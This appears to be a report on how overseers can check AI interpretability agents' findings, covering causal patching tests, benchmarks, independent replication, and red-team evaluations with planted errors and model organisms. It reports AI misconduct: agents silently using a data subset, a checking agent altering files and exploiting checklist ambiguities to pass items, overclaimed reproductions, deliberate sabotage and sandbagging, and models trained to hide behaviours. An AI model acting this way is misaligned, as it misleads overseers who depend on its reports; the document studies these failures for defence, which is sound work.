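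A checker can settle this with a sentence that has the same structure but different names: "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". A script runs the network on this sentence, saves head 9.9's output at the last word, and inserts it at the same place while the network processes the sentence about Mary. If the head passes on a name, the network should now give "Anna" a higher probability. If it passes on only a position, little should change, because the right answer in both sentences is the name that appears first.

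The script can measure the change with logits, the raw scores that the network gives to possible next words before it turns them into probabilities:

effect = (Anna − Mary) after the patch − (Anna − Mary) before the patch

where each name stands for its logit. The copying claim predicts a clearly positive effect, and the position claim predicts an effect of about zero.

Wang and colleagues' results make copying the much more likely answer. They calculated what each name mover would write if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the top five predicted words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

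The agent may have missed this because its patching tool reported probabilities. Raising Anna's logit by 2 would lift a probability of 0.01% to only about 0.07%, which is easy to overlook. The agent may also have confused what determines where the head attends with what the head writes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a paper about misleading patching results, describes how earlier heads send the name movers information about which position in the sentence to avoid. Position therefore affects where head 9.9 attends, but the head writes a name.

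Before running the test, the checker should write down the prediction and the smallest effect that would count as a pass. The script should then average the effect over a few hundred pairs of sentences that the agent hasn't seen, and apply the same patch to other heads for comparison. A trusted model can help turn the agent's claim into a prediction, but the script can measure the effect without help from a language model.

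### Settings and missing effects

A causal test has more settings than this example suggests. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define one:

- the size of the parts (layers, heads or neurons)
- whether to change a part's whole output or only one connection
- the value to put in its place
- the words at which to make the change
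- whether the change removes information or restores it
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They found that a circuit's score can depend heavily on choices that look unimportant, and that no two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices. An agent that picks these settings after seeing some results can probably find a combination that supports its claim, perhaps without meaning to. The checker should therefore fix the settings in the script and change them only for a recorded reason.

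If disabling part of a network has little effect, the result is harder to interpret than if it has the wrong effect. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the network's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. A checker who saw only that result might conclude that the name movers do nothing.

Khan and colleagues ran into the same problem when they gave their agent HyVE a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the backbone, HyVE proposed that one head was among the main heads carrying the third number. Ablating the head did not reduce accuracy, so HyVE rejected the idea and proposed that the head was a backup. Ablating it with two stronger heads already disabled cut accuracy from 41% to 12%, which confirmed the second proposal.

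It is therefore worth disabling components in combination before accepting that one of them is irrelevant. A circuit of 26 heads has 325 pairs and 2,600 groups of three, and a script can test them all on a small network. On a large network, the checker will have to choose which combinations to test, and could start with components that seem to do similar jobs.

### An agent against published explanations

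Another way to judge an agent is to give it circuits that people have already explained. Haklay and colleagues used six.

| Task | Example and right answer | Target model | Components | Published roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "…John gave a drink to": Mary | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17": a number above 32 | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 blocks of neurons | 2 |
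| Acronyms | "The Chief Executive Officer -> CE": O | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | The colour of one object from a list: blue | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | The contents of one box from a list: apple | Llama 7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent received 20 example prompts and the list of components, and studied each component separately. It could look at attention patterns, patch activations, and use the logit lens, which reads a component's output as if it were the network's final prediction. In each round it analysed the latest results, wrote several hypotheses and designed experiments to tell them apart. Its instructions required patching. Afterwards, Claude Opus 4.1, the agent's underlying model, grouped components with similar functions.

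Haklay and colleagues ran the component analysis three times per task. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds for each component. For comparison, they gave the same model a fixed batch of experimental results on ten prompts and asked for an explanation in one pass. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the published roles. Both systems did fairly well but did not consistently match the experts, and the agent did not consistently outperform the one-pass system.

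The agent may still have learned something from the experiments that the scoring missed, because only the final answer counted. For example, it tried head 9.9 on sentences about companies and concluded that the head works only for human names. That finding would be useful if true, but it earned no credit. The matching was also lenient. In the greater-than task, for example, a judge had only two published roles to choose from and would be right half the time by guessing.

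### When the published answer is doubtful

Some of the disagreements were not clearly the agent's fault. An earlier study had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of them.

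That is still far more often than chance, and the original label was for one task, not for text in general. "Often attends to the previous token" would be a fair description. But an agent that gave this description could score lower than one that repeated the published label.

The entity-tracking circuit had a bigger problem. Its published explanation puts 40 heads in one group, whose job is to fetch the name of the object in the right box. In 500 examples, one of these heads attended most to the right object 90% of the time, and another did so 2% of the time. For a third, the logit lens put a wrong object first in 66% of cases. (A head can contribute to a task in ways that these measurements miss, so some of the odd ones may still belong.)

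A checker who has a published explanation of a circuit should test it the same way as the agent's explanation. If the two disagree, the checker can look for a sentence on which they predict different outputs and run the model under study on that sentence.

### Memory and noise

Another drawback of using published circuits as tests is that the backbone may have been trained on text about them, as Claude Opus 4.1 was with the indirect-object circuit. The judge, GPT-5, also recalled parts of it, and in the one-pass system Claude called head 9.9 a "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published explanation perfectly, despite having it in memory.

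Asking the backbone model whether it recognises a circuit is a quick check, but it catches only direct recall. Claude said every time that it did not recognise the entity-tracking circuit, then often guessed a mechanism much like the published one. Such a guess can be correct, but the experiments may then have added nothing, and the overseer learns little about how the agent would do on a circuit that is hard to guess.

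Haklay and colleagues' noise test is one way to find out whether the experiments mattered. They mixed each real result with a shuffled version of it:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the agent sees the real result, and at α = 1 it sees only a scrambled one. The experiment used both extremes and five levels from 0.5 to 0.9. The agent's accuracy dropped above 0.7, so it was not relying on memory alone. The effect was small at lower levels, either because the agent may have fallen back on memory or because it may have recovered the pattern despite the noise.

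An overseer could use this test even when nobody knows the right answer. If an agent gets completely scrambled results and still gives the same confident explanation, its explanation did not come from the experiments.

### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that needs no published explanation. It rests on the idea that if two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the network's output. One part of a head's weights (KQ) determines which words it attends to, and another (OV) determines what it writes. The script swaps each part separately and compares the probabilities of all possible next words before the swap, P, with those afterwards, Q. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

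JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q)

This is zero if the swap changes nothing. Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance, and the distance between two heads is the average over the two kinds of swap:

dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD for the KQ swap + √JSD for the OV swap)

The silhouette score then measures whether the agent has put similar heads together. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group:

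silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 scores 0.33. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. Haklay and colleagues measured the distances on 40 examples per task and averaged the silhouette scores over all heads.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean | One pass, mean | Correlation with accuracy |
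|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

The last column is a rank correlation between the silhouette score and how well a grouping matched the published one.

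On the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, the agent's groups were clearly better than random but clearly worse than the experts'. A score of 0.03 means a typical head was about as close to a neighbouring group as to its own. Results varied between runs. The agent's best grouping scored 0.12, while the best one-pass grouping scored 0.21, as high as the experts'. A team could run an agent several times and keep the most coherent grouping.

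The correlation of 0.74 suggests that the score reflects something real in that circuit, but the correlation was close to zero for the same task in Pythia. This may be partly because four of the seven published groups in Pythia contain only one head each, and the silhouette of a single-head group is zero by convention.

The measure's main weakness is that it doesn't test the agent's descriptions. An agent could group the name movers correctly, describe them as detecting French, and get the same score as if the description were right. The swap test also covers only attention heads. If two heads have little effect on the 40 examples, swapping them will change little, so they will look alike even if they do different things. A checker can use the score to test the grouping, but needs patching experiments to test the descriptions.

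### Circuits with known answers

Khan and colleagues built their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, to avoid reference answers that are doubtful or that agents may have memorised. It has 84 small transformers, with 163 components to explain in total. Each network began as a short program for a task such as counting or sorting. A compiler turned the program into a transformer, and further training made its weights look more like those of an ordinary network. Each component's job is known because the program is known. Khan and colleagues left out two indirect-object circuits in case the agents remembered them.

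HyVE had to give each component one of five role tags, describe what the component does, and describe what the whole network does. A role tag counted as correct only if it exactly matched the known one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both graded the descriptions, and the lower of the two grades counted. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen-3-Coder |
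|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role tag | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Description of the component | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Description of the whole task | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without error | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because someone who gave every component the more common tag for its type, without running any experiment, would score 0.64. Of the 43 attention components, 32 are "aggregators", and of the 120 blocks of neurons, 72 are "mappers". The descriptions are a better test, and even the best backbones got only a little over half of the available marks on them.

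Most of HyVE's problems came after it had formed a hypothesis. On a sample of 17 components, a human rater scored how well each hypothesis followed from HyVE's observations, and each of the three frontier backbones averaged 1.94 out of 2. Their planned tests scored lower, at 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini and 1.24 for Claude. GPT-5.4 then lost much of its advantage because its code often failed. Common errors included arrays of the wrong shape and misuse of the supplied functions.

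This is fairly good news for an overseer, because trusted code can take over the step of running the causal test. A fixed, well-tested patching script would remove many of the coding errors and produce a result that the agent can't misreport, though it would not fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

A good benchmark score also doesn't guarantee good work on an ordinary network. Human raters checked each model's descriptions of the ten components in the Llama addition circuit. They judged eight of Claude's correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's, although Gemini had led on descriptions in the benchmark. Gemini often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the logit lens showed the answer in that component's output. The logit lens showed the answer strongly in two late blocks of neurons, yet ablating either one made almost no difference to accuracy. One circuit is a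 small sample, but this mistake is easy to check for by ablating the component.

### What a weaker checker might manage

Qwen-3-Coder is the kind of small open model that a team might choose as its trusted checker. Its description score of 0.25 suggests that such a checker might do poorly, but the score doesn't measure checking, because Qwen had to explain the components itself. A checker reads an explanation that somebody else has written, and if a trusted script runs the experiments, the checker doesn't have to write working code either.

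On the other hand, the human rater found that 59% of Qwen's own hypotheses were only partly supported, usually because Qwen had added details it had no evidence for. A model that adds unsupported details to its own hypotheses may well accept such details in another model's.

People find that difficult too. Khan and colleagues measured agreement between two human raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.83 when the raters judged whether a description was right and could see the known answer, but only 0.37 when they judged whether a planned experiment would properly test a hypothesis.

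For example, HyVE proposed that a certain attention head computes the running fraction of letters that are "x", and planned to ablate it. A drop in performance would show that the head matters, but not whether it attends equally to all the letters so far, which is how it really works, or mainly to the x's. One of the descriptions in the benchmark got this wrong. To catch the error, a checker only has to print the head's attention for a sequence such as c, x, a and see whether the three letters get equal weight.

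A team can measure its checker on AgenticInterpBench by giving it right and wrong descriptions along with the experimental results, and counting how many of each it accepts. The team can also use the benchmark's networks as a source of planted errors for tests of the whole system. Running HyVE on a frontier backbone cost between $0.40 and $1.76 per circuit, so a team can afford many examples.

Until someone has done this, a weak checker is safest to use on claims that name a component, an input and an expected change in the output. These are easier to check than to produce, because the agent may have rejected dozens of ideas before reaching a claim that one script can test. This advantage mostly disappears for a claim such as "these are all the components that matter", because checking it requires searching for what the agent missed, which may be as hard as the original investigation.

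### True but partial explanations

Tests of a whole circuit usually ask whether it can do the task alone. The script ablates everything outside the circuit and calculates how much of the network's preference for the right answer remains:

score = 100 × (right name − wrong name) in the circuit alone / (right name − wrong name) in the full network

where the names again stand for their logits. Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87%. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

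A circuit with a high score can still be missing parts. Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full network, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two did behave alike when the heads were chosen at random, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09 in the logit difference. The logit difference was 3.56 before any heads were removed. A much simpler circuit, without the backup heads, had almost the same score for doing the task on its own.

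Wang and colleagues explain the circuit in three steps: find the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that is left. This explanation works for the usual sentences. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) inserted the words "Mary was happy" just before John gives the drink. Both names then appear twice, so the three steps leave no name to output. They estimated that GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time. The figure was about 77% on similar sentences that Wang and colleagues had tried.

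The circuit alone outperformed the full network, scoring 129%. When "Mary" appeared three times, it scored 259%. Nainani and colleagues traced these high scores to the test itself. The script ablated everything outside the circuit, which also blocked the signal that "Mary" was repeated, so the circuit could detect only the repetition of "John", which in effect gave away the answer. A checker who required a score of at least 80% would have passed the circuit, so the rule should also reject scores well above 100%.

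A label can also be right about every sentence in the task and still miss most of what a component does. Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 lowers the score of the right name, and called it a negative name mover. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the same head on ordinary text. They found that when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head lowers that word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses "love". This behaviour accounts for about 77% of the head's effect and explains why it lowers the right name's score. Tests limited to sentences about Mary and John would not have revealed this more general role.

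There may be no single right explanation of how a network does a task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, then tested every possible circuit inside it. They found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly, with an average of 536 valid interpretations each. Larger networks had more explanations, and networks trained on several tasks had fewer. These are toy networks, and nobody knows how bad the problem is in a language model.

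Whether having 85 circuits matters depends on what the explanation is for. Any one of them is enough to predict the network's output, but someone who deletes one to remove a behaviour may find that another still produces it.

A partial explanation can pass every test if all the test sentences resemble the ones used to develop it, or if the tests check only whether the named components are enough to produce the behavior. The best remedy is to look for an input on which the explanation predicts the network will fail, as Nainani and colleagues did by adding three words to a sentence. If the network succeeds anyway, the explanation may still be useful, but the checker should record which kinds of sentence it covers and not let anyone rely on it for others.

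## Re-running an agent's experiments

Testing one component at a time leaves much of an agent's report unchecked. The report may also give a score for the whole circuit, a comparison with randomly chosen components, or a pattern across a dataset, all of which rest on experiments the agent ran itself. A person or a model can check these results by replicating the experiments, ideally without knowing what the agent found.

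### Why a report alone is weak evidence

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer-science papers. An automatic reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading conference. Reviewing agents that could also read the code and logs gave them 4.60. The two reviewing systems differed in other ways, so access to the code may not explain the whole drop. When the researchers themselves compared the papers with the underlying files, they found results or settings that didn't match in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's.

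In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had a language model look for flaws such as selective reporting in research by AI systems. Its verdicts were right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it had the logs and code. In one case, a system reported 71% accuracy on a test where the maximum should have been about 70%, because the researchers had deliberately mislabelled 30% of the examples. The code showed that the system had used only part of the data, which its paper didn't mention.

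Reading the code also shows what the agent meant by its terms. Chenhao Tan describes an agent whose "validation" of a circuit only checked whether each component was on the list the agent had started with, without running any experiment.

### The procedure

The checker first compares the saved plan with the code. Every planned step should appear in the code, and every choice in the code that could change the result should appear in the plan or the report. Zhang and colleagues found mismatches in 18% to 33% of papers, depending on the agent, such as a planned comparison that the agent never ran.

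The checker then deletes the agent's saved results and runs the code in a fresh copy of the original environment. Otherwise the program may load an old number instead of computing a new one. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark in which agents re-run published research code, and found 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file. If the code breaks, the checker should make the smallest repair that works and record it. In the paper's tests, agents that found the cause of a problem and fixed it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for agents that rewrote the program.

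Next, someone repeats the experiment, given the question, the plan and an outline of the code, but not the report or its results. A replicator who knows the answer should be 0.66 is likely to keep looking for bugs until the answer is 0.66 and then stop. To save time, the replicator can run the smallest experiment that would still support the main claim. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) chose their targets this way in *RECLAIM*, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce results from 100 machine-learning papers.

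The checker should decide in advance how close the two results have to be. A fixed margin is simple, but it ignores how much the result varies by chance. If the original result x has standard error s, and the repeated result y has standard error t, then a better measure is

gap = |x − y| / √(s² + t²)

A gap above about 2 would be unusual if the two experiments measured the same thing and used separate data.

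The last step is to try the finding on new data and on another model. New data are the more important test, because a claim about how a network completes acronyms should hold for acronyms the agent never tried. Results from another model are harder to interpret, because a component such as head 9.9 in GPT-2 small has no exact counterpart in a different network. The checker has to restate the claim in more general terms, such as "some late heads copy a name to the output". *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes several senses in which two models might have the same circuit. A finding that fails in the second model may still be true of the first.

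### MechEvalAgent

Bai and colleagues automated this procedure in MechEvalAgent, the agent that sometimes edited the files it was checking. It runs on Claude Code and uses Goodfire's Scribe to work in notebooks. They tried it on 30 research outputs, ten of each kind in the table.

| Kind of output | Example | Checklist items passed | Average time for a human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's replication of a known result | How a model completes acronyms | 75.0% | 1.0 hour |
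| An agent's work on an open question | How a model represents sarcasm | 75.7% | 2.3 hours |
| Published research by people | How a model stores facts | 78.9% | 3.35 hours |

MechEvalAgent answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The coherence questions cover whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code follows the plan, and whether the effects are large enough to matter. The reproducibility questions include whether each block of code runs and does the intended calculation. To answer some of these, the same model repeats the experiment in a fresh session without the report, and a separate agent compares the new results with the original ones, allowing a 5% difference. The remaining questions cover whether the finding holds on another model or new data, and whether any new method works on a similar task.

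Bai and colleagues ran every evaluation three times, and an item passed only if it passed all three runs. This rule catches more flaws than a single run but also raises more false alarms. If each run independently had a 60% chance of detecting a flaw and a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound item, three runs would detect the flaw 94% of the time and fail the sound item 14% of the time. Requiring only two passes out of three raised agreement with human experts to 89.4%.

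Under the stricter rule, agreement was still above 80%, but the experts passed most items, so an evaluator that passed everything would also have agreed with them on most items. The failures are more informative. The experts found 87, and MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and 51 that the experts had not.

These figures also give a rough idea of how many flaws both MechEvalAgent and the experts missed. MechEvalAgent found 118 failures in total. If it and the experts had found flaws independently, the total would be about 87 × 118 / 67, or 153, which leaves about 15 that neither found. The real number is probably higher, because a flaw that is hard for one checker to find is often hard for the other.

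Most of the additional failures MechEvalAgent found were in parts of the review that take people a long time. In one project, the agent called its circuit important although disabling it had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components. The human expert had written only that the justification was insufficient. But people found 20 failures that MechEvalAgent missed. In one of these, an agent presented a figure of +0.13 as an average over a whole task when it came from translation alone.

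Bai and colleagues also tested two limited versions, one that read only the report and one that could read the code but not run it. These versions agreed with the experts only about 45% of the time on average, which is worse than tossing a coin for each item. Without experiments to consult, they missed flaws and also failed far too many items that were sound.

More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. A single block of code that crashed could count as a reproducibility failure, even though agents often fixed such errors in the next block, so the first figure doesn't mean that 90% of the findings were wrong. Published human research did only slightly better on the checklist than the agents' work. More worryingly, none of the 20 agent-written projects passed the item on statistical uncertainty, which requires error bars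 or something similar, while 60% of the human projects did.

### The acronym circuit

One agent looked for the circuit that completes acronyms. To show that its circuit behaved like the full model, it reported a correlation of 0.66 between their outputs. When MechEvalAgent repeated the experiment, it found a circuit that overlapped with the original but got a correlation of 0.72. The difference is about 9% of the original figure, which is outside the 5% margin. A discrepancy appeared in all three runs.

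The difference came from the shortcut mentioned earlier. The agent had used only the dataset's first 20 examples without disclosing it, whereas MechEvalAgent had followed the instructions and used the whole dataset. The human expert who reviewed the project found nothing wrong.

Rerunning the agent's code would probably have produced 0.66 again, since the code would have used the same 20 examples. The discrepancy appeared because MechEvalAgent worked from the instructions instead of the code. A rerun checks that the code produced the reported number. It doesn't check that the code did what the agent had set out to do, which an independent repetition can.

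The mistake also made the result look worse, so it doesn't seem to have been an attempt to overstate how good the circuit was. It may not have mattered much, because if the figure is an ordinary correlation across 20 examples, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.85, which easily includes 0.72. The replication therefore didn't refute the finding, but it showed that the agent had much weaker evidence for it than a reader would have assumed.

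A mismatch doesn't show which side made the mistake. In 76 of RECLAIM's 400 attempts, agents ran the right experiment but got a result outside the accepted range, and Salunkhe and colleagues couldn't tell the agents' errors from random variation or differences in hardware. The best way to find the cause is to change one thing at a time. In the acronym case, a checker could run the original code on the whole dataset. If the answer became 0.72, the missing examples would explain the difference.

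### How far to trust these results

Three of the study's authors judged the 30 outputs, with only one judge per output, so we don't know how often two experts would have agreed. The authors also rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they had built it and wanted it to work. Some of the 51 additional failures reflect different readings of the checklist. For instance, MechEvalAgent counted repeated blocks of code as redundant where the experts often didn't.

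The tests on new data and models were lenient. MechEvalAgent had up to three attempts to show that a finding held in a new case, and needed only one success to pass it. A finding that held for only 30% of new cases would have about a 66% chance of passing in any one run. Chenhao Tan says that even human reviewers disagree about what it means for a study to generalise, and that his group does not yet know how to evaluate an evaluator like MechEvalAgent.

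The study also doesn't show how well a weak trusted model would do, because it used Claude Code, a capable commercial agent. Even this agent had trouble following instructions. When told to copy code and run it exactly, it sometimes ran only certain functions or changed the copy without mentioning it. Bai and colleagues also noticed that it was reluctant to give negative feedback and used ambiguities in the checklist to justify a pass.

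Finally, the study looked for flaws of any kind, most of them presumably honest mistakes. Deliberate flaws are harder to find. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that human auditors who could re-run the code fully identified 17% of them, and that the best AI model identified 32% without running experiments. A successful replication is therefore good evidence that a number is real, but not that an untrusted agent was honest.

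### Who should repeat the experiments

An overseer has three main options, and can combine them.

| Replicator | Cost | Skill | Risk of sharing the agent's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted model running fixed scripts | Low, mostly computing time | Good for standard tests, poor for unusual ones | Low for measurements, though a bug in a script affects every finding it checks |
| Untrusted model from another developer | Moderate | High | Considerable in choosing experiments and reading results |
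| Person | About 2.2 hours per output | Good at judging what a result means, slower at checking code | Lower, unless the person leans on an AI assistant |

With fixed scripts, the trusted model only has to choose a test and fill in details such as the component and the dataset. It can't accidentally alter the code as MechEvalAgent did. Scripts work well for ablation and activation patching, which are similar from one circuit to the next. However, a script library won't cover an experiment that the agent invented.

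For those experiments, the trusted model would have to write or repair code, and the evidence on weaker models is discouraging. Salunkhe and colleagues tested four cheaper models, three of them with freely downloadable weights. Whether a team could trust any of these models is a separate question. The best one reproduced 41% of the papers released with code, data and model weights. For papers without released code, no model reproduced more than 15%. An interpretability team can make the job easier by saving the agent's whole environment, since some of these attempts failed only because the software wouldn't install.

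When a weak model tries to replicate an agent's findings, its successes are much more informative than its failures. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of the agent's findings are sound, and that the weak model reproduces 41% of the sound findings and 5% of the unsound ones. A successful replication raises the chance that a finding is sound from 80% to 97%, but a failed one lowers it only to 71%. If the model could reproduce 93% of the sound findings, a failure would lower the chance to 23%. An overseer who rejected everything the weak model couldn't reproduce would lose 59% of the sound findings.

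The replicator also shouldn't decide whether it has succeeded. In RECLAIM, MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successful reproductions, but the benchmark's auditor confirmed only 10 of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed only 19, while the auditor confirmed 27. Stronger models have a similar problem. The agents that Nadgir and colleagues tested were right 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A trusted script can instead compare the replicated result with the original.

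The main reason to use a second untrusted model is its skill. The best agents in Nadgir and colleagues' tests reproduced nearly every result when they had the original code. MechEvalAgent usually finished in under 30 minutes for agent-written projects and in about an hour for human-written ones. The second model should have read-only access to the original work, as Zhang and colleagues' reviewers did, and make any changes in its own copy.

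The replicator should also come from a different developer, unlike MechEvalAgent's, which was a fresh session of the same model that had done the research. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they share a developer or a base architecture. Individually accurate models, which an overseer would want, also tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine leading models from seven families provided only about two independent votes' worth of information. Those models were judging text, though. When a replicator runs an experiment, the target model produces the measurement, so shared errors mostly affect which experiment the replicator runs and how it interprets the result.

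A trusted model can also direct a stronger one. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model learned to replicate papers by giving instructions to a far larger coding model, and the pair did better than the larger model alone. An overseer could use this arrangement to have the trusted model choose the experiments. The untrusted model would still write the code, so someone would have to check it or take the final measurement with a fixed script.

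Having people re-run the experiments is the slowest option. The average of 2.2 hours covers a full review in which the expert reproduced the work and tested whether it generalised, so one person could do about 18 in a 40-hour week. AI assistance can speed this up. Nadgir and colleagues had five people reproduce published results with and without an agent, and the sessions without one lasted 2.11 times as long. Five of the 25 unassisted sessions hit the three-hour limit, while none of the assisted ones did. But in 19 of the 25 assisted sessions the agent did essentially all the work, so an overseer who wants a person's independent judgement may instead get another model's replication.

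For most findings, it makes sense to run the fixed scripts first and then use a second model for the experiments they can't handle. Human reviewers can then focus on cases where a replication disagrees with the original result or with other replications. Bai and colleagues found that disagreement among MechEvalAgent's three runs was a useful sign that a project needed a closer look.

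## Testing the safeguards with planted errors and an adversarial agent

To measure how many false findings the safeguards miss, an overseer has to submit some on purpose and count how many the safeguards accept. The overseer can't learn this from ordinary use, because nobody notices a false finding that passes every check. Waiting for a real case of sabotage won't help much either, since current models rarely attempt it unprompted.

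The simplest way to test the safeguards is to plant errors. Someone on the team introduces an error into a sound investigation, such as a label attached to the wrong feature, and sends it through the usual checks. This mostly tests how the safeguards handle honest mistakes. In a red-team evaluation, a person or a model is told to get false findings accepted and chooses how to do it. This tests whether the safeguards would work against an agent that misleads on purpose.

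### Roles, honest runs and two scores

The red team tries to get false findings accepted. The blue team builds and runs the safeguards, including the monitor, scripts, replications and human review. A referee picks the target models, knows the right answers and keeps score. The referee shouldn't belong to either team, since both want borderline cases decided in their favor.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used these roles to test whether people could identify models that deliberately underperform. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of at least 90% that each underperforming model was sandbagging and at most 50% that each innocent one was, and support each accusation with evidence that the referee found clear. Under similar rules, rejecting a finding on a vague suspicion would not count as a success for an interpretability team's safeguards.

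The test also needs honest runs, in which the same agent studies the same target models under its normal instructions. The referee shuffles these with the red team's runs and hides from the reviewers which is which. Most of the runs should be honest, because reviewers who expect half the findings to be false will look harder than they normally would.

The evaluation then produces two scores:

miss rate = false findings accepted in red-team runs / false findings submitted in red-team runs

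useful share = sound findings accepted in honest runs / sound findings submitted in honest runs

In a hypothetical test, the red team submits 60 false findings and the safeguards accept 3, a miss rate of 5%. The honest runs produce 150 sound findings and the safeguards accept 120, a useful share of 80%. A team should always report both figures, because safeguards that rejected everything would have a miss rate of 0% and be worthless. It should also limit reviewers to the time they would have in real use.

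The team can then run a trusted model alone on the same tasks. If it produces 130 sound findings in the same time, using the untrusted agent adds risk and yields fewer sound findings.

### Why the answers have to be known

If an agent studies an ordinary network and the blue team rejects its finding, nobody can be certain whether the rejection was correct, because nobody knows the true explanation. For the same reason, a red-team model instructed to submit a false explanation might accidentally submit a true one.

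Networks compiled from known programs, like those in AgenticInterpBench, solve this problem for circuits. To test a search for hidden goals, researchers train a behaviour into a model and call the result a model organism, by analogy with the flies and mice that biologists study.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 model organisms built on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. Each behaviour comes in four versions, which combine two ways of teaching it (example conversations or documents describing it) with two kinds of training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models taught with documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before the training against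 confessing, and on about 2% after the stronger kind.

### What AuditBench found

The investigator agent in AuditBench ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it listed ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 set-ups, running each 16 times on every target model. The table shows some of the results.

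| Extra tool | What it gave the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | The target's continuations of many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Messages the target wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The target's answers after the tool had written their first words | 51.6% |
| Petri | Records of 50 test conversations by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
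| Honesty steering | The target's answers with its activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

"Scaffolded" means a second model wrote a wide variety of prompts for the tool. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, the same three techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat alone.

Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by almost four points. On the hardest models, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best one improved on it by only about two points.

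Individual cases could look much better than the averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 run out of 16 with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 or 15 with each of three other tools.

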